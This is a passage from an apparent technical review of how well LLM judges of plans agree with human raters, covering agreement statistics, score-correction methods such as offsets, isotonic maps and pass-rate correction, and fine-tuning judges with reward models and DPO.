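| Meets the requirements | 77.1% | 83.6% (0.33) | 83.8% (0.26) | 78.0% (−0.09) |
| Soundness | 72.5% | 80.5% (0.32) | 77.3% (0.03) | 69.6% (0.05) |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% | 65.8% (0.33) | 50.0% (0.09) | 64.1% (0.22) |
| Feasibility | 36.4% | 70.9% (0.23) | 62.8% (0.16) | 73.3% (0.20) |
| Likely outcomes | 73.4% | 78.6% (0.41) | 75.6% (0.01) | 55.4% (−0.05) |

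Claude agreed with the experts about whether a plan met the requirements for 78% of goals, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly below zero. Gemini and GPT-5 agreed with the experts about equally often on likely outcomes, but only GPT-5 did clearly better than chance. The experts also found the trained model's plans less feasible and slightly less clear, which can't be seen from the overall preference alone.

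The majority vote of the three judges agreed with the experts on 69.2% of goals, with a kappa of 0.30 and a margin of about 0.20. GPT-5 alone did better on both measures, although the intervals overlap. Adding less accurate judges doesn't necessarily help.

The models were much stricter than the experts when both checked individual rubric items. For the trained model's plans, the models' majority vote accepted only 35% of the items that the experts had accepted, but it rejected 97% of those the experts had rejected. Goel and colleagues think that the two groups treated partly met criteria differently. The models accepted an item only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and well justified, while the experts were more lenient. A pass mark based on the models' scores would therefore reject many plans that the experts found acceptable, though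 these results don't show which standard is better.

The experts and the rubric scores still agreed that the trained model was better, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the judge. When the judges compared the two models' plans directly on machine learning goals, Claude preferred the trained model's plan 51.8% of the time, GPT-5 62.2% and Gemini 80.0%. A jury can therefore be useful for comparing two planners even if it judges individual plans poorly, but researchers need to report each judge's results separately. As with Planorama, the plans that people preferred may not be the ones that help more.

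### Setting up the comparison

The plans should come from the planners and tasks that the judge will be used on. A random sample shows how often people and the judge agree in normal use. If nearly all of those plans are good, a second sample with more weak and borderline plans is needed to test whether the judge can tell weak plans from good ones. The two samples need separate results, because a combined figure would depend on the share of plans from each. None of the plans should have been used to write or tune the judge's prompt.

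Human raters and the judge should get the same information, definitions and answer options, with plans in random order and no sign of which model wrote them. At least two people, and preferably three, should independently rate a random share of the plans, so that their agreement with each other can serve as the baseline. Raters should be mixed across tasks so that one strict rater doesn't determine the result for a whole group of tasks. If people disagree widely on a criterion, as they did on overall quality in SelfReVision, rewriting the criterion is better than looking for a judge that matches them.

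The number of plans limits how precisely agreement can be measured. If the judge and a person agree on about 75% of plans, the 95% interval is roughly 15 percentage points either way with 30 plans, 8 with 100 and 5 with 300. These intervals assume that the plans are independent. Ten plans for the same task provide less information than ten plans for different tasks.

For other measures, such as kappa, the bootstrap gives an interval without a special formula:

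1. Draw tasks at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep all the plans and ratings for each task together, and count a task twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Calculate the agreement between the judge and people, the agreement between people, and the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Tiwari used 5,000 such samples but drew individual answers rather than whole questions, each of which had three answers, so the published intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Even so, they overlap widely, running from 0.145 to 0.405 for LLaMA's correlation with people and from 0.178 to 0.491 for Qwen's. The 300 answers were therefore too few to show from these intervals which judge's scores followed people's more closely.

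The interval for the difference in step 3 matters most when researchers want to know whether the judge can replace a person. Before collecting ratings, they should decide how large a shortfall they would accept on each criterion. If they would accept 0.10 and the interval runs from a shortfall of 0.25 to an advantage of 0.15, the study hasn't shown that the judge is good enough, even if the average difference is close to zero.

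## Correcting the scores with a small set of human labels

If a judge disagrees with people in a consistent way, developers can often correct its scores without changing the model. They have people rate a sample of plans, compare those ratings with the judge's scores, and use the differences to adjust later scores. This works well if the judge always scores plans one point too high. It can't fix scores that have little to do with the quality of the plans, because adjusting a score doesn't add information about the plan.

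The evidence comes from judges of medical advice, drawings, chatbot replies and questions about maps, not from judges of step-by-step plans. The closest case is GroupTravelBench, where the judge read whole conversations that ended in an itinerary. The same arithmetic applies to plans, but the effects may differ in size.

### Subtracting an offset

The simplest correction is to subtract the judge's average bias from every score. If the differences between the judge's scores and people's scores have a standard deviation of one point, 50 plans rated by both are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.28 points.

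Each judge model needs its own offset. In *PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three urban planning students answered 40 questions about planning maps, and four models scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average scores were 1.377 from GPT-4o mini, 1.342 from GPT-4o, 1.289 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.255 from GPT-5.4. The models ranked the answers similarly (every rank correlation was above 0.75), so they differed partly in strictness. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 halfway through a project would lower the average score by 0.12 even if the answers were equally good.

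These figures only compare the judges with each other, so they don't show which one is right. A single offset may not fit every type of question. When Chen and colleagues compared average scores for the eight question types, the correlation between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 was only 0.548.

The offset also depends on whose ratings the judge should match. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and had judges decide whether a model's reply dealt properly with the missing information. GPT-5.5 passed 84% of 50 replies, while one clinician passed 52% and another passed 70%, so its offset is 32 points relative to the first clinician and 14 relative to the second. Grok 4.3's pass rate was 14 points above the first clinician's and 4 points below the second's.

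### Fitting a map from judge scores to human scores

An offset moves every score by the same amount, but the correction needed often differs from score to score. In the five-plan example from the first section, the judge's bias was 1.4. The table compares subtracting 1.4 from every judge score with replacing each judge score by the average human rating of the plans that received that score.

| Plan | People | Judge | Minus offset | Mapped |
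| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The mean absolute error falls from 1.4 to 0.88 with the offset and to 0.6 with the map. With a pass mark of 4, all five plans fail after the offset is applied, including the two good ones, while the map gives the correct verdict on every plan. The map would do worse on new plans because it was fitted to these five.

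The map should be monotone, meaning that a higher judge score never becomes a lower corrected score. Isotonic regression is a standard way to ensure this. It starts with the average human rating for each judge score and merges neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose the judge gives 20 plans a 3 and 10 plans a 4, and the average human rating is 2.8 for the first group and 2.5 for the second. Both scores then become 2.7, the average across all 30 plans.

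The correction needs enough human-rated plans at each judge score. With 25 plans at a score and a standard deviation of one point in their ratings, the average human rating is accurate to about 0.4 points. Fitting more numbers takes more data, as when Qu and colleagues used expert labels to choose TripScore's weights. Either kind of correction should be tested on labelled plans that were not used to fit it.

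A map is especially useful when a judge scores too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, with about 100 drawings at each level from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings whose correct score was 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 whose correct score was 5. Adding the same offset to every score would correct one end of the scale and make the other worse.

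A map could stretch the scale again, but it couldn't separate drawings that received the same score. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4, so any map would give all 48 the same corrected score. Zhang and colleagues recommend calibrating the scores afterwards but didn't test this.

When the prompt included 30 drawings scored by humans, five for each level, GPT-5 recognised 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5, up from 22%. For drawings that deserved a 0, the figure rose only from 35% to 41%.

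The study used equal numbers of drawings at each level, which would be a problem for fitting a map. If very few people in a clinic draw an unrecognisable clock, a 1 from GPT-5 is much more likely to be a real 1 there than it was in the study. A map for plans should likewise come from the mix of good and bad plans that the judge will score in use. People can rate extra plans that received a rare judge score, because the map treats each judge score separately.

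No map helps much if the judge's scores barely follow people's. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, compared two model judges with people on health chatbots' answers in three Indian languages. The judges gave nearly everything a high score. Relative to the average, their scores varied only about a quarter as much as people's, and the correlation with people was about 0.13. The best straight-line correction is

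corrected score = H̄ + r(s_H / s_J)(J − J̄)

where J is the judge's score, H̄ and J̄ are the average human and judge scores, s_H and s_J are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation. The corrected scores have r times the spread of the human ones and explain r² of their variation. With r at 0.13, that is under 2%, so nearly every answer would end up close to the average human score. The average would be right, but the scores would say almost nothing about which answers were good.

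The two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40, so the judges had a standard in common that people mostly didn't share. Their average scores still ranked the three chatbots in broadly the same order as people did, which may be enough for a rough comparison between systems.

### Averaging over the judge's score probabilities

A judge that answers 4 may have been almost as likely to answer 3 or 5. If developers can see the probability of each score, they can use G-Eval's weighted average instead:

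score = Σ k · p(k)

Suppose the judge gives one plan a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and another plan a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. Both plans get a 4 if we use the most likely score, but their probability-weighted averages are 3.6 and 4.4.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average score with the most likely score, using four models and two collections of paired answers, RewardBench and MT-Bench. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases. When the models scored RewardBench answers one at a time, without writing out reasons, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

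Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. When only the most likely score was used, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama did so in 35%. Each tie counted as half right, but the average score was higher for the better answer in about 70% of those pairs.

Asking for reasons first often weakened the benefit, because the model had usually settled on one score by the time it finished explaining. This is a problem for plans because judges often need to write out what each step changes. Wang and colleagues also found that some small models needed to give reasons when choosing directly between two answers. For plans, it is probably safer to keep the reasons, run the judge several times and average the scores.

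Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, needs no human labels, but it doesn't remove leniency. If a judge puts all its probability on 4 and 5, the average will be at least 4 however bad the plan is. Human ratings are still needed to check the averages and, if they are too high, to fit a function that corrects them.

### Pooling several judges

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that differ between them but not the ones they share. If each of m judges has errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the pooled error is

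σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

When the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.5, averaging the scores of four judges reduces the typical error by 21%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 29%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

Afrasyab tested several ways of combining four judges' verdicts on the 50 medical replies. The table gives the kappa with each clinician.

| Who has to pass the reply | Stricter clinician | Other clinician |
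| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two judges | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three judges | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four judges | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Pooling the four judges' verdicts did not improve agreement with the clinicians over the best single judge. Requiring all four to agree did as well as Grok alone for the stricter clinician and worse for the other. The stricter clinician rejected 8 of the 31 replies that all four judges passed. Voting also added little in Goel and colleagues' study of research plans and in Dai and colleagues' study of robot attempts.

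With only 50 replies, these comparisons are imprecise. The interval for the 0.56 runs from 0.27 to 0.79, and the clinicians' kappa with each other was only 0.47. Picking the best of many rules on a small sample also tends to make the winner look better than it is. Grok's lead is therefore a reason to test it on more labels before adopting it.

A panel can still keep a model from being the only judge of its own work. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, compared with 30% for the other three judges. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 16 points to 11. The remaining gap could be due to chance.

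### Having a second model review the verdicts

Another option is a meta-judge, a second model call that checks the first verdict. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has agents plan trips for simulated groups of two to six people. Each agent asks about preferences, deals with conflicts and writes an itinerary. Gemini 3 Flash then rates the whole run, or trajectory, from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the agent invented facts and whether the itinerary suits the group's needs.

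In a second call, the same model reviews the judge's reasoning and gives it a score s from 1 to 5. The final score is

final score = 100 × average of (r − 1)/4 × s/5

where r is the rating on each criterion. A run with a 4 on every criterion gets 75 if s is 5 and 60 if s is 4. The review can lower a score but never raise one. It left 98.4% of 15,596 verdicts unchanged and reduced the scaling factor by only 0.4% on average.

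Cheng, Hu and colleagues had used the same step a year earlier in TravelBench, a test of conversations with a single user, which they describe in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025). The step lowered about 3% of roughly 1,500 scores. The researchers checked the lowered scores by hand and found real errors that the judge had missed, mostly invented facts. They don't report checking the scores that the meta-judge left unchanged, so we don't know how many errors both the judge and the meta-judge missed. Both used the same model, which could easily miss the same error twice.

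To check the GroupTravelBench judge, three people rated 100 trajectories on the same criteria. The mean absolute error was 0.77 between the judge and people and 0.62 between people. In TravelBench, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. The judge's error is slightly higher in both, but the gap may be overstated because the human figures measure each person's distance from the median of the three ratings, which includes that person's own.

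If the three ratings are 2, 3 and 5, they differ from their median by 1, 0 and 2, an average of 1, and from each other by 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2. With three raters, the average difference between two people is always twice the average distance from the median. Two people therefore differed by about 1.24 points on average in GroupTravelBench and 0.96 in TravelBench, so the judge's scores were closer to individual people's ratings than those ratings were to each other. No judge could have had an average error below 0.62 against the individual ratings in GroupTravelBench, because the median has the smallest average distance from the three ratings.

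This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge can get a low error by avoiding extreme scores. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5 and unrelated to each other, on average two people would differ by 1.6 points, but a judge that always answered 3 would differ from them by only 1.2.

This judge can also give a high score to an itinerary that doesn't work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's itineraries averaged 92.3 out of 100, but only 8% passed all nine rule-based feasibility checks. Cheng and colleagues had told the judge to leave those checks to the rules, so correcting its scores to match human scores wouldn't close this gap.

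### Learning a soft prompt

A soft prompt changes how the judge reads a text, not just the score that comes out, but leaves the model's weights alone. A language model turns each word fragment in its prompt into a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra lists at the start that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them to make the human score more probable, by minimising

L(P) = −Σ log p(y | P, x)

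where P is the soft prompt, x is the ordinary prompt with the text to be judged, y is the human score, and the sum runs over the labelled examples.

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 32 vectors for four open-weight models, which rated shop chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Agreement with people improved for all 12 combinations of model and criterion. With its soft prompts, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria.

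But some of the starting points were very poor. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results for toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's α. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, about 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Judge's setup | α |
| --- | --- |
| Short rubric | −0.54 |
| Short rubric, scores reversed afterwards | 0.39 |
| Guideline written for the human annotators | 0.64 |
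| Short rubric and soft prompt | 0.75 |

The judge had partly read the scale backwards, treating 5 as the most toxic score instead of the least. A few dozen human labels would have revealed this, and the longer guideline fixed most of the error without any training. It makes sense to try better instructions first.

Training the soft prompts also took 9,615 labelled replies, which is far from a small set, and Janusko and colleagues didn't test how well the method works with fewer. Developers need access to the model's internals, and they have to train again if they replace the judge, because each soft prompt is specific to one model.

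### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes developers only need to know what share of a planner's plans are good. A judge's pass rate mixes good plans that it passes with bad plans that it passes:

observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of good plans that the judge passes, and FPR is its false positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

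Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the block-stacking study by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts have a TPR of 54/55 and an FPR of 38/45. The correction changes GPT-4's pass rate from 92% to (0.92 − 0.844) / (0.982 − 0.844), or 55%. This matches the true pass rate exactly, but only because the error rates come from the same 100 plans.

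The small denominator makes the estimate for new plans unstable, because dividing by 0.137 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about seven. If GPT-4 happened to pass 95 new plans instead of 92, the estimate would rise from 55% to 77%, and if it passed 89, the estimate would fall to 33%.

The error rates are uncertain too. If the new plans and the labelled ones are separate samples, the standard error of the corrected rate π is approximately

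SE = √[V(observed) + π²V(TPR) + (1 − π)²V(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)

where V(x) = x(1 − x)/n, and n is the number of plans behind each rate. The table applies this to GPT-4 and to Gemini 3 Pro with a reference plan, using the error rates from the *Agent Planning Benchmark*. The numbers of new plans passed are invented so that both judges point to the same true rate.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
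| Good plans passed | 54 of 55 | 401 of 413 |
| Bad plans passed | 38 of 45 | 44 of 307 |
| Errors in the observed rate multiplied by | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| New plans passed | 92 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Corrected rate | 55% | 55% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 1% to 100% | 43% to 67% |

GPT-4's interval covers almost every possible pass rate. If people checked 100 of the new plans, the interval would be about 45% to 65%, so those labels would be more useful for measuring the pass rate directly than for correcting GPT-4's scores. Correcting Gemini's scores is useful because developers can reuse the same labels for later batches of plans and narrow the interval by having Gemini score more plans.

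Reusing the labels assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the new plans. A planner that makes subtler errors could raise the false positive rate, and the correction would then overestimate how many plans are good. If GPT-4 passed only 80 of 100 new plans, the formula would return an impossible −32%, which would mean that the error rates have changed or the samples are too small. Even an accurate correction can't identify which of the passed plans are bad.

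## Fine-tuning a judge on human preferences

Fine-tuning changes a judge's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes a plan, so it might help the judge detect a missing step, which correcting its scores can't do. Developers can train a judge on people's scores, train a reward model on pairs of plans, or use direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of judgments. Most of the evidence comes from judges of chat answers, images and videos, and models rather than people produced many of the preferences in the training data.

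### Training on scores

In supervised training, the model reads the instructions and a plan, and learns to assign a higher probability to the score a human gave that plan. The loss is the same as for soft prompts in the previous section, but training now changes the model's weights. If the training examples also include written explanations, the judge learns to explain its scores too.

This loss depends only on the probability the judge gives to the correct score. Suppose a person gave a plan a 5, and two judges give that score the same probability. If one judge puts its remaining probability on 4 and the other puts it on 1, they have the same loss, although the first is closer to the person's score.

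*Wide-Horizon Thinking and Simulation-Based Evaluation for Real-World LLM Planning with Multifaceted Constraints* (2025) uses supervised training to build a judge of travel plans. The researchers had two models write about 2,000 plans, ran each plan in a simulation, and trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, to reproduce the simulated traveller's written assessment and score. The trained judge is faster than the simulation, but it learned the opinions of simulated travellers, not real ones.

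### Training a reward model on pairs

A reward model outputs one number for each plan. Its training data are pairs in which one plan is marked as better, so nobody has to decide whether a plan deserves a 3 or a 4. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TripTailor*, a travel-planning benchmark, trained one for itineraries with the standard loss:

L(θ) = −E log σ(r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r))

- x is the user's request
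- y_c is the better plan and y_r the worse one
- r_θ is the reward model's score, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability
- E is the average over all training pairs

If the better plan scores 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, then σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

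The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank plans, but its scores don't show whether a plan is good enough to use. Developers who need a pass mark still have to compare the scores with human ratings.

### DPO on pairs of judgments

DPO can train a judge that explains its verdict. The training pairs contain two written judgments of the same input. For the mug plan without the washing step, the better judgment might point out the omission and the worse one might pass the plan. The loss is

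L(θ) = −E log σ(β[log(π_θ(j⁺ | q) / π_ref(j⁺ | q)) − log(π_θ(j⁻ | q) / π_ref(j⁻ | q))])

- q is the judge's whole input, including the instructions and whatever it has to judge
- j⁺ is the better judgment and j⁻ the worse one
- π_θ is the probability that the judge in training gives to a judgment
- π_ref is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the judge from before DPO
- β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a change from the reference model

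The two logarithms are called log-ratios. Suppose that training makes the better judgment about 7.4 times as probable as it was, a log-ratio of +2, and the worse one about 0.37 times as probable, a log-ratio of −1. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.1 × (2 − (−1))) = −log σ(0.3) = −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.55, even though the better judgment would have become less probable during training. Many developers therefore add a supervised term that rewards the better judgment directly. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) gives this term a small weight, partly to prevent over-optimization.

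The pairs usually come from sampling several judgments from a model and sorting them by whether the verdict matches a known label. For one of its judges, *J4R* (2025) sampled 20 judgments per input and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. Inputs whose judgments were all correct or all incorrect produced no pair.

Sorting judgments by verdict doesn't check their reasoning. A judge that guesses between two plans is right half the time, so a judgment that cites an imaginary flaw can still count as the better judgment.

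Con-J, the method in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), uses human preference labels to sort the judgments this way. Ye et al. (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, report that Con-J did better than a reward model trained on the same preference data. In *FairJudge* (2026), by contrast, the better judgment comes from a stronger model and the worse one from the current judge. This teaches the judge to imitate the stronger model and any leniency it has.

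### Gains on general benchmarks

*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 examples. It used three types of pairs, meant to teach the judges to write useful critiques, reach correct verdicts and understand what makes a response good or bad. It tested the judges on 13 benchmarks, of which seven used pairwise comparisons, four used single ratings and two used classification.

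The judges had the best overall results, and even the smallest beat GPT-4o on the pairwise benchmarks. The abstract of the 2024 version reports that one judge came first on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. A survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), gives an average pairwise accuracy of about 81%. These benchmarks test judges of model responses in general, so the results don't show how well the judges would do on plans.

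Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) got similar results with far less data in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. The "plans" in their method, EvalPlanner, are plans for evaluating an answer. The judge reads the user's request and writes a list of checks before seeing the two answers. It then carries out the checks and picks a winner.

The 22,000 training pairs needed no human labels. For general requests, a model answered a slightly altered version of the request, and its answer counted as worse for the original. For maths problems, answers with the correct result counted as better. Saha and colleagues sampled five evaluation plans per request and carried out each one eight times, four times with the answers in each order. They began with supervised training on correct judgments and then ran two rounds of DPO.

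The table shows the accuracy of two Llama models, each with 70 billion parameters, before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 before | After | Llama 3.3 before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 84.0% | 93.9% | 85.4% | 93.8% |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, misleading style) | 64.9% | 80.0% | 69.5% | 82.1% |
| FollowBenchEval (several constraints) | 44.4% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 65.4% |
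| JudgeBench (hard knowledge, maths, code) | 50.3% | 50.9% | 48.6% | 56.6% |

For the last three benchmarks, the judge had to choose correctly with the two responses in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.1 gained about 10 points on RewardBench but less than one on JudgeBench, so a large gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a large gain on another.

FollowBenchEval is probably the closest to judging plans, because one answer in each pair meets all the constraints in the request and the other doesn't. The better trained judge still failed on more than a third of the 205 pairs.

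In a smaller experiment, the researchers separated the effects of supervised training and DPO by training Llama 3.1 on 2,500 maths problems and testing it on RewardBench. Supervised training on written judgments raised accuracy from 84.0% to 86.8%, and DPO raised it to 90.5%. Training on verdicts alone gave 86.2%, so in this case learning to write out the reasoning added little until DPO trained the judge to tell good judgments from bad ones.

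### A travel planner that uses DPO

Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Human Preference Alignment for Natural Language Planning with LLMs*, used DPO to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a plan instead of only the whole. The score for a plan x with D steps is

R(x) = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + r_D(x)

where r_t(x) is the score for step t. A sum can favour plans with more steps if most step scores are positive, but this matters less when every itinerary covers the same number of days.

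The reward model guides a repeated search. In each round, a language model writes several itineraries, the reward model scores them, and the language model rewrites the parts that score badly or violate constraints. The search had a success rate of 84.3% on TravelPlanner, a public travel-planning benchmark, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. On trip planning in another benchmark, Natural Plan, its success rate was 87.1%, compared with 74.8%.

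These results are good evidence for the whole system but not for the trained judge, because the study doesn't test the judge separately from the rewriting. The study checked its claim of better alignment with human preferences using three other reward models instead of people. These models scored the system's plans 1.6 to 2.5 points higher than those of the best alternative. Reward models are a doubtful substitute for people here, since the six tested in Planorama were little better than chance at picking the more helpful plan. The two-page paper also doesn't explain where the preference pairs for DPO came from.

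### TripTailor: a trained judge loses to a prompted one

Shen and colleagues compared their reward model with prompted judges on the same itineraries. To make the training pairs, they took requests that a model had written to fit real itineraries. They counted the itinerary behind each request as better than another real itinerary that covered the same cities and number of days and belonged to a similar request.

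Both itineraries in a pair were therefore good plans for someone. The reward model could learn which one suited a request, but its training data had no examples of the made-up trains and long detours that language models put in their plans.

The researchers tested both approaches against a manual ranking of 100 plans generated by three language models. The prompted scores were averages of the scores from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

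| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted models | 72.2% | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Reward model | 57.9% | 52.4% | 55.0% |
| Both combined | 61.3% | 90.5% | 72.9% |

The percentages fit a sample with only 21 positive cases, presumably the plans that people ranked above the real itinerary. If so, the prompted judges picked 18 plans, 13 of them correctly, and the reward model picked 19, 11 of them correctly. The percentages would also fit twice these numbers. A sample this small is not enough to measure the gap between the two precisely.

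In the main evaluation, the combined method accepts a plan if either judge does, so it has high recall but also accepts more bad plans. If the same rule applied here, the counts imply that both judges picked the same plan only six times and were right five of those times. Requiring both judges to agree would reduce false positives but miss most of the good plans.

The choice of judge also changed which planner seemed best. The prompted judges rated 23.2% of o1-mini's itineraries above the real ones, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. The reward model reversed the order, favoring 12.4% of o1-mini's itineraries and 22.3% of GPT-4o's.

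The reward model had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models it was compared with, and it had not been trained on human preferences between plans. This comparison therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning makes judges worse.

### CR-Planner: learning from results

A judge can also learn from what happens after a step. *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CR-Planner, in which small trained critics choose what a larger model does next. The critics compared possible next steps rather than complete plans, on programming, maths and document search tasks.

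To produce training pairs, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations from each step. The search checks the final answers against known correct ones and credits the steps that led to correct answers. When two possible next steps started from the same point, the researchers treated the higher-scoring one as the better of the pair. They then trained the critics on these pairs with a pairwise ranking loss.

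The trained critics raised GPT-4o's success rate on 307 programming problems from 10.1% to 17.6%. They also worked better than GPT-4o did as a critic, both on these problems and on searches for biology documents. This supports training a judge for a particular task, even when a much larger general model is available.

The critics helped other models less. Claude 3.5 gained 4.6 points and Llama 3.1 gained 2.6, compared with 7.5 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues think this is because the training data came from GPT-4o's attempts. Another possible reason is that the other models produced fewer good steps for the critics to choose from. In either case, how much a critic helps one planner is a poor estimate of how much it will help another.

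### Plan-RewardBench: trained and prompted judges on agents' runs

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared many judges on 1,171 pairs of agents' runs. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, includes the agent's messages, tool calls and the results, so the judges could see what happened as well as what the agent intended. Some of the worse runs in these pairs were real failures, and others were good runs that the researchers altered slightly, for example by making the agent ignore an updated constraint.

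The table gives the best result in each group of judges, so one row can combine results from several models.

| Judges | Overall | Hard planning over several turns | Recovering from errors | Refusing unsafe requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 prompted models | 70.0% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| 6 reward models | 69.2% | 66.2% | 75.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 models trained to write judgments | 66.5% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 62.4% |

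The best prompted model and the best reward model scored nearly the same overall, but a group of 12 has more chances to produce a high score than a group of three. A fairer comparison is with Qwen3-4B, a small prompted model that scored 67.4%. The three models trained to write judgments all scored lower, despite having 14 to 32 billion parameters. Their training apparently had not prepared them well for judging agents.

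Every group struggled with long runs, and several judges fell below chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens. Judges also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls and pointless retries, a problem similar to giving credit for a mention.

A panel of three models supplied the labels, which may have favoured prompted judges. Two people checked 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the type of task), but these figures don't measure how often they agreed with the panel.

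Training on the right kind of data may help more. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the individual steps tool-using agents take, concludes that larger models do better but that size isn't enough without specialised training.

### RoboJudge: a large gain on robot videos

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest improvement in agreement with people. Its judge scores computer-generated videos of robots or human hands doing a task, giving one score from 1 to 5 for physical realism and another for following the instruction. It doesn't judge written plans, but it does have to detect whether an object ends up in the right place.

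The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 12,351 videos. After supervised training, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several judgments and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. A judgment earned a reward only if its score matched the label exactly. The table also includes two outside benchmarks.

| Measure | Before training | Supervised | Plus reinforcement learning |
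| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with people | 0.401 | 0.700 | 0.719 |
| Exact matches | 28.5% | 43.8% | 47.3% |
| Mean squared error | 2.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| VideoPhy2: correlation on physical realism | 0.179 | 0.299 | 0.346 |
| VideoPhy2: correlation on following the request | 0.412 | 0.552 | 0.572 |
| Physion-Eval: J | 0.056 | 0.105 | 0.093 |

The final judge also beat the best proprietary model in the study, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a correlation of 0.630.

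Part of the improvement was better calibration, which is possible without fine-tuning. The study's results for random guessing imply that the human scores have a variance of about 1.47. With a correlation of 0.401, the best straight-line correction of the original model's scores would leave a mean squared error of about (1 − 0.401²) × 1.47, or 1.23. This correction alone could have produced about three quarters of the fall in error from 2.66 to 0.79. But it couldn't have raised the correlation, so training must also have improved the model's ability to tell good videos from bad ones.

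The gains were smaller on outside videos. Correlation rose by 0.32 on the researchers' own test but by only about 0.16 on VideoPhy2. On Physion-Eval, the trained judge's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, stayed close to 0. A J of 0 means the judge can't tell good from bad, and 1 means it makes no mistakes.

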